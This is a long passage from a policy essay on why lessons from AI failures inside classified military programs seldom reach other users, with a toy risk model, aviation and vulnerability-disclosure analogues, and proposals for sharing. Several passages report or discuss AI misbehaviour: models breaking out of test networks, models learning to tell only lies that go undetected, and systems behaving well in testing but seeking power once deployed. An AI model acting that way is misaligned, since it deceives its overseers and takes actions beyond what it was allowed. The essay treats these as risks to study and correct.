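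The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools was too small to justify the cost. Nobody documented what they had learned, though the department was buying several other AI systems to help prevent suicide.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to look for storm and fire damage in aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model had trouble telling different kinds of dwellings apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. The Air Force found much the same weakness in its experimental missile detector. FEMA officials told the contractor about their model's weaknesses but didn't write them down for their own colleagues, and the agency later renewed the contract for another year.

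Project Maven, a program with many secrets, did better at learning from its own contracting mistakes. Its officials told GAO that their first contracts had lacked clear requirements, so they couldn't hold companies to account for weak results. They wrote more specific terms into later contracts and began testing small purchases before making large ones. These lessons concerned contracts rather than targeting errors, and the Pentagon had no procedure for sharing such lessons with other buyers. Officials at all the agencies said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

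These 13 purchases aren't a representative sample, and the auditors asked about procurement, not accidents. But secrecy can't explain why FEMA didn't share what its staff had noticed, since they could have posted one unclassified paragraph about dwellings for the whole government to read. The agency had retired the system by February 2026, and the auditors' report may now be the only written record of what the staff noticed.

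## Can a failure inside a secret program still prompt correction elsewhere?

Lessons about Osprey gearboxes and aerial images failed to spread for reasons other than secrecy. Many people who are hopeful about AI nevertheless expect society to learn from the small failures of weak systems and correct their causes before stronger systems can do catastrophic damage. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, "people should notice that this is an issue" well before it becomes catastrophic.

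The argument is not specific about who notices a failure. When a model fails on a classified network, perhaps only one analyst and a few colleagues notice. Anyone else whose model has the same fault depends on what information gets out.

### Carlsmith on correction

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines whether failures would prompt correction when AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. By "correction" he means that people notice such behaviour and stop the system from gaining or keeping that power. This might be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

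Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean cases that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems. He would prefer them early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. A model that puts a new date on an old record isn't seeking power, and Carlsmith says false statements by the early language model GPT-3 wouldn't count as a warning of power-seeking, the behaviour that worries him most. But his reasons for doubting that warnings will be enough also apply to many ordinary faults.

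People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a model for the lies they catch, they may teach it to tell only lies they won't catch. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would detect, so small failures could become rarer while the cause remains. Some companies or governments may understand the risk and continue anyway, for profit or to keep up with a competitor. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but decades later the problem was still getting worse.

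He still thinks correction might well be enough. A serious incident could lead companies to recall products, governments to pass laws or sign treaties, and industries to change their standards. Most of these responses require publicity. A program that hides a failure can withdraw its own model, but legislators can't respond to one they haven't heard about.

Some later writers are less hopeful. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that calls for a halt to the most advanced AI development, sets out eight criteria an event must meet to prompt an effective response. Among other things, it must come early enough, surprise people, make a strong impression and turn them against further development. The essay expects military command systems to do badly on these criteria. Outsiders can't know how fully armed forces use AI, which limits the audience, and commanders who see AI speed up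 their work will probably want more of it.

Those criteria suit a worldwide policy change but are too strict for ordinary corrections. A hospital, for example, can check the dates in its patient summaries without a shocking event to prompt it.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to the term "warning shot" because people say they will take a danger seriously after one, but count an event as one only if it convinces them. Defining a warning sign as a failure or near miss that leads people outside the program to change something is open to the same objection, since the definition can't be used to predict which failures will become warning signs.

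### Four conditions for a warning sign

For a failure in one program to become a warning sign elsewhere, it has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone detects the failure.
2. Someone able to act hears of it.
3. They believe it.
4. They see that it applies to them.

Failures are harder to detect in war than in most civilian work. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, points out that a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and applicants sue when hiring software discriminates. A commander often can't find out who was in a building, and is under pressure to call the operation a success. Sullivan cites military research that attributes about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Openness doesn't guarantee detection either, since Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it searched its old test records.

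Classification interferes most directly with the second condition. The person who hears about a fault must also be able to act on it, and a reporter can't change the model.

Outsiders struggle to believe claims when they can't examine the evidence. Even open disclosures attract suspicion. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quotes Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who said that a company's warning about its unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

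People may also believe an account but decide that it doesn't apply to them. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted in the same article, said that the break-ins happened only because testers had deliberately turned safeguards off. A company that leaves its safeguards on could read that and stop worrying, even if its test network had the same open connection. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a worse misreading in a hypothetical scenario where a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies argue that the disaster proves they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

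All four conditions have to hold, so their chances multiply. If each had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of holding once the previous ones held, a failure would meet all four about 24 percent of the time.

### The routes out of a secret program

News of a secret failure can get out in at least six ways, which differ in speed, technical detail and trustworthiness.

| Route | Speed | Detail | Credibility |
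|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Hours to weeks for the event, months or years for the cause | Poor on software unless an inquiry publishes its findings | High for the harm, lower for AI's role |
| Leaks | Usually months | Uneven | Moderate, and better with several sources or documents |
| Legislators | Days to ask, months or years to get an answer | Potentially full in private, thin in public | Fairly high, though parties choose what to pursue |
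| Shared developer | Potentially days | Best of the six | High, because engineers can reproduce the fault |
| Adversaries' observation | Anything from immediate to never | Good on movements, poor on software unless spies obtain documents | Low if a rival government makes the accusation |
| Late declassification | Often decades | Often excellent | High |

Failures that cause visible harm are the hardest to suppress. Within a month of the strike on the school in Minab, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. He could say so without knowing what the targeting software had done, so he probably learned little from the strike that he could use. Readers can also draw very different lessons from later accounts. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first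 ran Project Maven, blames two decades of neglect of targeting as a career. A software company might reasonably conclude that the problem was staffing.

Visible harm can lead to a detailed public account, though, when the armed forces publish their inquiry. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes what Navy investigators found. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and two returning jets were labelled "unknown". The investigators cited a false belief that Link 16 and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. This wasn't an AI failure, but a year later anyone designing software that depends on such a network could learn from it.

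A leak produced the closest public counterpart to the invented clinic error. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response, but the report was false, and according to unnamed sources, AI had been used to produce it. No ship sank and no one died, so without the sources the public might never have known. The leak still took months, and leaks can also be exaggerated when repeated. Campbell (2026) briefly summarized CNN's story the same day under the title *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

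Legislators reacted within days. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the false report and the Minab strike. All three are senior Democrats on committees that oversee secret programs. Their public letter relied on press reports, though they may have known more that they could not disclose.

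Their request also depends on inspectors general who can act freely. In November 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) had protested an overhaul of the Pentagon inspector general's office, which they feared would weaken oversight and deter whistleblowers. Members of the minority party can demand answers but normally can't issue subpoenas on their own. Congress can achieve lasting change when it acts. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes in a letter that the Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the Pentagon's independent testing office, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam more than a decade earlier.

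A developer that supplies both the secret program and the public could correct the fault quickly. Once its engineers know what to look for, they can reproduce the fault in the commercial model and fix it in an ordinary update. Customers such as hospitals would benefit without learning that a military program had found the fault. But the developer may not be able to see what its model does on a classified network, and its cleared staff may not be free to tell their colleagues. A fix also wouldn't reach competitors whose models have the same flaw because they used the same training method. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a government agency should be able to make all relevant providers correct a weakness that one of them reports, but the proposal covers only publicly deployed systems.

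Adversaries sometimes know things that a government hides from its own citizens. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes MizarVision, a Chinese company that says it located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war and exposed how US carrier groups refuel. The company may be exaggerating to advertise its skill, and ships are far easier to observe from space than software errors. Spies can learn more than satellites can show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* includes a note on the secret history of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In 1944, its officials believed they had prevented any substantial leak to foreign spies. Soviet intelligence knew at the time that they were wrong, but the page containing the mistake stayed secret until 2014.

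An adversary that discovers a fault in a targeting model has a strong incentive to exploit it quietly. If it announced the fault, many people would dismiss the claim as propaganda.

Much is now known about the Goldsboro bomb and the Able Archer exercise because historians eventually got the original documents, after 52 years and 32 years respectively. The Pentagon memo that DefenseScoop reported on describes outdated classification and declassification procedures as "endangering" the department's mission. Even the usual ten-year limit on classification is very long for software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, institutions will have much less time to adapt. In that case, a document released after ten years could help people understand how an organisation missed a fault, but it would almost certainly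 come too late to fix the model.

### A model with ten deployments

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much the routes matter. Suppose ten organisations use AI systems with a shared flaw, and each is equally likely to be the next to run into it. An organisation fixes its own system after one failure. The other nine also fix theirs if the failure is open, but change nothing if it is secret.

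If all ten deployments are open, the first failure corrects them all, so there is exactly one.

Now suppose six are open and four are secret. The failures stop at the first open one, which always adds one to the total. To this we add any secret failures that happen before it. Compare a single secret deployment with the six open ones. Each of the seven is equally likely to fail first, so the secret one has a 1/7 chance of failing before any open one does. With four secret deployments, the expected total is

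1 + 4 × 1/7 = 11/7, or about 1.57.

The result is much worse if the flaw appears only in the four secret deployments. No failure in an open deployment can then prompt a fix, and if the secret programs share no information with each other, all four eventually fail.

Suppose instead that each secret failure has a 25 percent chance of getting out and correcting everyone, close to the 24 percent from the four conditions. The first failure happens anyway. The second happens only if the first didn't lead to correction, which has a probability of 0.75, and so on:

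1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ = 2.73.

Finally, suppose that each failure independently has a 5 percent chance of being catastrophic. The chance that at least one of four failures is catastrophic is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

| Situation | Expected failures | Risk of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All ten deployments open | 1 | 5% |
| Six open, four secret, nothing shared from the secret ones | 1.57 | 8% |
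| Flaw only in the four secret deployments, 25% chance that each failure corrects all | 2.73 | 13% |
| Flaw only in the four secret deployments, nothing shared | 4 | 19% |

In this model, secrecy adds fairly few failures as long as open users can run into the same flaw. Giving each secret failure a 25 percent chance of correcting everyone in the mixed group of ten would reduce the expected number of failures only from 1.57 to about 1.39. When the flaw appears only in secret deployments, the same chance reduces the expected number by more than one. Sharing is therefore most valuable for flaws that outsiders couldn't find on their own.

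#### How far to trust the numbers

The assumption that secret and open deployments run into the flaw equally often is doubtful. In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the seven models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, according to Xinhua. The expected total for the mixed group rises from 1.57 to 2.33 if secret deployments run into the flaw three times as often as open ones, and falls to 1.31 if they run into it half as often.

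Many public AI failures lead to no known correction. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined responses to 1,060 public AI incidents and found technical changes to prevent a recurrence in only 112, or 10.6 percent. Changes to laws or policies followed in 79. Companies may have made other fixes without announcing them. AI companies made most of the technical changes that the study counted, and it didn't measure whether other users of similar systems also made changes.

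If an open failure has a 10.6 percent chance of correcting everyone, the model gives about 6.4 failures with ten open deployments and 7.6 with six open and four secret. Secrecy adds more failures than before but accounts for a much smaller share of the total, and most of the repeated failures would happen even if nothing were secret.

The model also assumes that every organisation fixes its own system after one failure. OpenAI had two months of warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so some programs will need several failures. Corrections also take time, and a second deployment can fail while engineers are still fixing the first. The least realistic number is the uniform 5 percent risk of catastrophe. An error in a targeting system can kill many people at once, while most errors in patient summaries affect one person. If secret deployments are more dangerous on average, the model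 underestimates the harm of keeping their failures secret.

### Where a shared flaw is likely to appear first

One reason to worry less about secrecy is that far more people use AI in the open. Even inside the Pentagon, much of the use is unclassified. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives an estimate of 80,000 American personnel for the Maven Smart System. These are counts of people rather than errors, but if a model muddles dates, someone writing an unclassified memo would probably run into the problem first. That person would be freer to complain, although a complaint inside the Pentagon wouldn't automatically reach a hospital using the same model.

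The officials who see secret failures also have unusual power to act on them. They can suspend a weapon, refuse to renew a contract or demand that the developer explain the failure. A developer may take one complaint from a large military customer more seriously than many from the public. If the developer then corrects its commercial model, secrecy will have done little harm to anyone else.

But powerful officials don't always want to find faults. Sullivan cites the Pentagon's AI strategy, which tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for a review of funding for exercises that don't use AI meaningfully. An officer who reports that a model is unreliable may look like an obstacle the strategy is meant to remove. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that secrecy means fewer people help make a policy, which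 can make the policy worse. A small group can act quickly, but it can also agree on the wrong explanation with nobody outside to challenge it.

Some faults may arise only in classified conditions. The government may have retrained a model on secret data or relaxed its refusals. The government's documents may also include false reports that an enemy planted to deceive analysts, a risk most hospitals don't face. More generally, Carlsmith argues that a system can behave well throughout testing and then misbehave when deployment brings new information and opportunities. A classified network could offer both, including access to weapons systems that a public chatbot never has. Even an excellent public record could therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave there.

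These faults fit the last two rows of the table and are the hardest for outsiders to verify. If an official announced that a model had fabricated an intelligence report, a researcher without access to the report, the instructions and the classified version couldn't tell whether the model was at fault or a person had misused it.

Governments can also choose which failures to release. In her letter, Warren complained that the Pentagon had withheld weapons-test reports from the public even though all were unclassified. She saw this as an attempt to avoid disclosing information the public needed to judge whether expensive weapons were safe and effective. A department in a dispute with one AI supplier could similarly publicise that company's mistakes and keep quiet about those of its competitors. Each account might be true, but readers would get a false idea of which models failed most often.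 Selective releases are still useful to engineers who can reproduce the fault themselves, but they are poor evidence for comparing suppliers or judging whether a whole program is safe.

### Failures that rival states hide from each other

Governments have an especially good reason to hide a fault from a rival that could exploit it. If China's armed forces knew that an American model attached new dates to old reports, they could feed it old reports. The United States would likewise want to know about faults in Chinese systems so that it could exploit them.

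The two sides may still share some flaws, because their developers often use similar training methods. Suppose the four secret deployments in the model belong to two rival states, two to each, and each state shares every lesson within its own government. If neither state tells the other, they will have two failures between them and about a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If they also shared lessons with each other, they would have one failure and a 5 percent risk.

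Rivals have shared information after a disaster. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radiation two days later and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, attributes this speed to the harm having crossed borders, its cause being clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existing with both blocs as members. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979, whose effects stayed inside the United States, produced no treaty. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

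Unlike a nuclear accident, a software error releases no radiation that a neighbouring country can measure. AI also has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency, which has long experience of investigating accidents for both sides. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems, and that China lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. Domestic emergency plans like these could help China correct its own failures, but they don't give Washington any information about those failures.

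Hidden failures may also make a race more dangerous. Each government sees its rival's parades and announcements but not its abandoned tests, so it can easily overestimate how well the rival's AI works. Sullivan notes that armed forces prepare for the worst case and therefore place a high value on adopting new technology quickly. If each side knew how often the other's systems failed, both might feel less need to hurry. But either side might also be tempted to attack while the other was weak, which is another reason to keep failures secret.

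Sharing information about a failure may not slow a race to build much more powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race between a leader and a follower. A disaster would hurt both equally, so a warning that convinces them it would be worse than they had thought lowers the value of leading and the value of following by the same amount, leaving the incentive to lead unchanged. If each side also believes it is the safer developer, a warning can speed up the race, because each becomes more anxious to keep the other from getting there first. In this model, a warning helps only if it also changes the rewards, for instance by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

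That argument assumes that the winner gets almost all of the prize. It applies much less to a fault in an existing system, because a government that corrects wrong dates in its intelligence summaries improves the system and gives up nothing. Rivals could therefore benefit from news of each other's ordinary faults even if no warning would persuade them to stop racing.

News of public failures already crosses these borders easily. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the American break-ins four days after Meta confirmed the last of them, and included the British test results. The false report about the Chinese ship took months to become public. Because the ship was Chinese, China's government had at least as much reason as the American senators to want that fault corrected, but it had no inspector general to ask.

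## How could the lesson of a failure be released without the secrets?

Officials who keep a failure secret often have a sound reason, and any scheme for releasing the lesson has to deal with it.

### The case for secrecy

An enemy can exploit a published fault until someone fixes it. Fixing an AI model may take a while, because engineers may have to retrain and retest it instead of changing a line of code. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Russia was already laying tyres on parked bombers, so she probably told it little it didn't know, but any other air force could now try the same thing.

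A disclosure can also reveal how much a government knows. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too shallow. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, later blamed this remark for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. His estimate is hard to check, because a sunken submarine seldom left evidence of whether May's remark had contributed to its loss. A report on an AI fault could do the same if it showed what a sensor had photographed or whose calls an agency had intercepted.

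People also speak more freely in private. An analyst who expects to see her mistake in a newspaper or a courtroom has a good reason not to write it down, and then even the people in her own program can't learn from it.

These arguments are strongest when the enemy doesn't know about the fault and the program is fixing it. Too often, programs keep a fault secret instead of fixing it. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American drones with $26 software. The military had known since the 1990s that the drones sent their video unencrypted, but had assumed local enemies wouldn't know how to intercept it.

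### Which details carry the risk

| Detail of an AI failure | What an enemy could do with it | Usually safe to release? |
|---|---|---|
| Target data, such as coordinates, images and source documents | Work out what the military watches and how | No |
| Prompts and instructions | Learn what analysts look for and write documents to mislead the model | Rarely |
| Thresholds, such as the score below which a person checks a result | Keep decoys above the score and real targets below it | No |
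| Mission, place and date | Identify the operation and the people in it | No |
| Type of fault | Try to trigger it | Often, especially once a safeguard is in place |
| Model family | Search the commercial version for the same fault | Usually, if the supplier is already public |
| Conditions in which the fault appears | Recreate them | Often, but not for target recognition |
| Remedy | Infer the fault | Usually |

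The last four rows matter most to outsiders, but they have exceptions. If the conditions in which a target-recognition system failed are released, an enemy can use them to camouflage its equipment, as with the tyres. A model that confuses dates is harder to exploit, because an enemy would have to plant suitable documents where American analysts would collect them.

### The clinic error as a tear-line report

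A tear-line report is a version of a classified report written so that people with lower clearance or none can read it. The name comes from a line across the page, below which a reader could tear off the releasable text. Suppose the program in the invented clinic case filed this:

> SECRET. On 9 May, while drafting the strike list for the northern sector, the model combined two reports on one building. An agent's report from last year described an arms depot. In a phone call intercepted on 6 May, a speaker mentioned that a clinic had moved in. The model listed the building as an arms depot, dated the entry 6 May, and gave it a confidence of 0.94. Staff must check only entries below 0.90, so this one did not require a check. An analyst who remembered the clinic removed the entry.

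The tear-line version could read:

> UNCLASSIFIED. A commercial language model (name and version) summarised two documents on the same subject, the newer of which contradicted the older. The model repeated the older document's statement, gave it the newer document's date and reported high confidence. The user had asked for one line per subject. Users can test for this fault by giving the model pairs of invented documents that conflict. Until the developer corrects it, the model should list each source with its own date, and a person should compare them.

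The hospitals that use the same model would learn from the tear-line version what to test, what to do in the meantime, and that they shouldn't rely on the model's confidence. They wouldn't learn about the agent, the phone call or the strike list, which they don't need to know about. The version also omits how often the error occurs, but a hospital can measure that in its own copy. Because it leaves out what nearly happened, a busy reader may not take the warning seriously.

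Writing up the lesson without the secrets takes only a few minutes, but getting permission to release it is harder because an official with the right authority may first have to declassify the description of the fault.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, set the rules for tear-line reports in its 2012 *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The rules generally require a tear-line report with any intelligence report that contains threat information, and call for "the broadest possible readership". An agency must answer a routine request for a tear-line within about seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. It must justify any refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency and then to the director of national intelligence.

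These deadlines are short for classified material, but the directive is about threats such as terrorist plots, and a model's tendency to misdate documents probably doesn't count as one. Agencies may also leave out compartmented information. The formal request procedure is for other intelligence agencies, so a hospital couldn't use it even if it knew the report existed.

### The safety privilege

The armed forces have a different method for the problem of frightened witnesses. A safety privilege keeps accident testimony confidential and bars its use for punishment, so that witnesses speak freely. In the US Air Force, a serious crash normally leads to two investigations:

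1. A safety board investigates first. It promises confidentiality to witnesses and to the contractors who built or maintained the aircraft. Commanders can't use what these people say to discipline anyone.
2. The board separates the facts, such as flight data and maintenance records, from the testimony, its own analysis and its recommendations. The Air Force uses all of it to prevent another crash but keeps everything except the facts confidential.
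3. A legal board receives the facts and questions the witnesses again, this time without promising confidentiality. It writes the report that the public and the families see.

An injured pilot sued makers of ejection equipment, who then asked for the statements he and others had given to a safety board. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that such statements could be kept confidential.

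An engineer from an AI company could speculate to a safety board about what was wrong with the company's model without giving evidence to the other side in a lawsuit. This is an advantage over most of the reporting laws that states and Congress have considered. The Air Force's major accident rate has also fallen, from about 44 per 100,000 flying hours in 1947 to fewer than two in a typical recent year, though better engines and training probably explain most of the drop.

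Outsiders get only the legal board's account, which may be the worse one. In November 2010 Captain Jeffrey Haney died when his F-22 fighter crashed in Alaska after a malfunction cut off his oxygen. The legal board blamed him for failing to recover from a dive. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the facts in the board's report didn't adequately support this conclusion, but the Air Force stood by the conclusion. Nobody outside could compare the legal board's explanation with the safety board's, which was privileged.

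Officials can also confuse a safety privilege with a military secret. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 case that shaped the state secrets privilege, the Air Force argued that releasing its report on a bomber crash would harm both flying safety and the development of secret equipment. Judith Loether, whose father died in the crash, found the declassified report online in 2000. It said almost nothing about the secret equipment but did say that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. (A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details of the aircraft could have been sensitive in the early Cold War.)

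The armed forces could extend the safety privilege to AI near misses, for which they don't normally convene a safety board.

### NASA's confidential reports

In 1974, a TWA crew crashed near Dulles after repeating a mistake that United had warned only its own pilots about. The crash helped persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start a national near-miss reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports.

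A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened, preferably within ten days. At least two analysts read the report and may phone the person for details. They remove names and other identifying facts, return the part of the form with the person's name, and put the rest in a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence, except for accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it in time and has not recently committed another.

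People have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. The FAA has since added other channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts at least eight voluntary programs for different kinds of aviation worker. It also cites an estimate that the FAA now receives reports of 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, a high share given that most are minor.

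But the FAA can still ignore what it receives. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 cases in the FAA's data since October 2021 in which an airliner and a helicopter near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these they had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots had also described close calls with helicopters there in reports to NASA over many years. None of this was classified, but the FAA had left the helicopter route where it was.

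NASA's analysts read full reports and publish the parts others can use, removing names much as a tear-line writer removes secrets. A similar office for classified AI failures would need staff with clearances, access to many compartments and no authority over anyone's career. The last condition matters because, as Wei and Heim point out, systems rarely succeed in both learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them. People who fear a fine may not file the most instructive reports.

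### Telling a vendor about a secret flaw

Intelligence agencies sometimes discover a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. They can report it so that the vendor fixes it for everyone, or keep it and use it to break into foreign computers. The US government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw. The process works like this:

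1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five more to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement within seven business days, it goes to a review board that meets monthly and can decide by majority vote. The board includes the Commerce and Treasury departments as well as the Pentagon and the CIA.
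4. If the decision is to disclose, the vendor hears within seven business days where possible.
5. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year.

An uncontested flaw could therefore reach the vendor in 13 business days. This is the best existing evidence that a secret agency can share a technical lesson quickly, but the results are only partly public. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the annual review sometimes changes an earlier decision. The government doesn't know how many of the 39 were later patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that data.

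The number of flaws the government kept is missing too. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress receives a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number that loopholes excluded. Without those totals, the public can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were nearly all of them or a small fraction. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

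#### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files over a network. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years and collected extraordinary intelligence with it. They also worried about what would happen if it leaked.

After learning that someone had stolen its EternalBlue tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts. The NotPetya attack in June also used EternalBlue, and the White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion. The American government blamed North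 Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

Defenders of secrecy can fairly point out that the worst damage followed publication of a working attack. The NSA's private warning to Microsoft was much safer because it gave the company time to write a patch before criminals had the tool. But the warning came about five years late, and far fewer computers would have been vulnerable in 2017 if it had come in 2012. It is not public whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ever reviewed this flaw.

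The agency also risked someone else finding the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates of that risk. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret exploits and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug records and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent a year. Over five years, those rates imply a chance of rediscovery between 25 percent (1 − 0.943⁵) and 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). RAND's sample is closer to what a spy agency holds, so the actual chance was probably nearer 25 percent. AI has since made flaws much easier to find, so an agency that keeps one secret today should expect others to find it sooner.

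Many hospitals still hadn't installed Microsoft's patch by May, even though the health service's digital agency had told them to in March and April. Recipients of a tear-line about an AI fault could easily fail to act on it too.

The process would need changes before it could handle the clinic error. It covers weaknesses that someone could exploit to compromise a computer system. A model that gives an honest user the wrong date has an ordinary defect, which nobody has to submit for review.

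### Proposals for AI

| Proposal | Who would decide on release | Their reason to refuse | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared incident board | The board, or the department it reports to | The report may embarrass that department or its suppliers | A bill; an earlier board for cyberattacks lost its members |
| Duty to tell the developer of a shared flaw | The program or an interagency board | They may want to exploit the flaw in foreign models | Nothing for AI defects |
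| Protected channels for cleared whistleblowers | An inspector general and the agency's head, then Congress | The agency's head may be responsible for the problem | General channels, none designed for AI |
| Automatic declassification dates | The official who classifies the report | Officials face penalties for releasing too much, not too little | General rules only |
| National hub with a classified side | The hub, with the agency or company that reported | Agencies fear leaks and companies fear lawsuits | Voluntary channels for some incidents |
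| International agreement on autonomous incidents | Each government | A rival could exploit what it learns | Nothing |

#### A board, and a duty to tell

The Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks, with members from the government and technology companies. In 2024 the board published a report, with plenty of technical detail, on an espionage case in which Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through Microsoft's servers. The board called the break-in preventable, listed the company's mistakes and gave recommendations that any cloud provider could use.

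In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were examining Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. An administration can do this to a board that exists only by executive order. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers proposed a successor in November. Such a board could examine the clinic error only if its members held clearances and agencies had to answer its questions. Its head would also need the power to publish over an agency's objection, or at least to tell Congress that the agency had objected.

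A duty to tell the developer would be narrower and faster. Intelligence agencies already have a similar duty, listed as "Duty to Warn" in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*. An agency that learns of a credible, specific plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim, with some exceptions, and can do so without revealing the source. This duty doesn't cover accidents, so it wouldn't require an agency to warn a patient at risk from a misdated prescription.

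A rule for AI could adopt the deadlines of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and its default of disclosure, so that a program would have to report a shared flaw unless an interagency board agreed to keep it secret. The rule should also allow the developer's cleared engineer to pass an unclassified description to the team that maintains the public model. The Banks-Gillibrand bill, by contrast, would make the company report to the Pentagon. Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have required the government to report to the company, though this is probably the cheapest of the six proposals.

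#### Whistleblowers and dates

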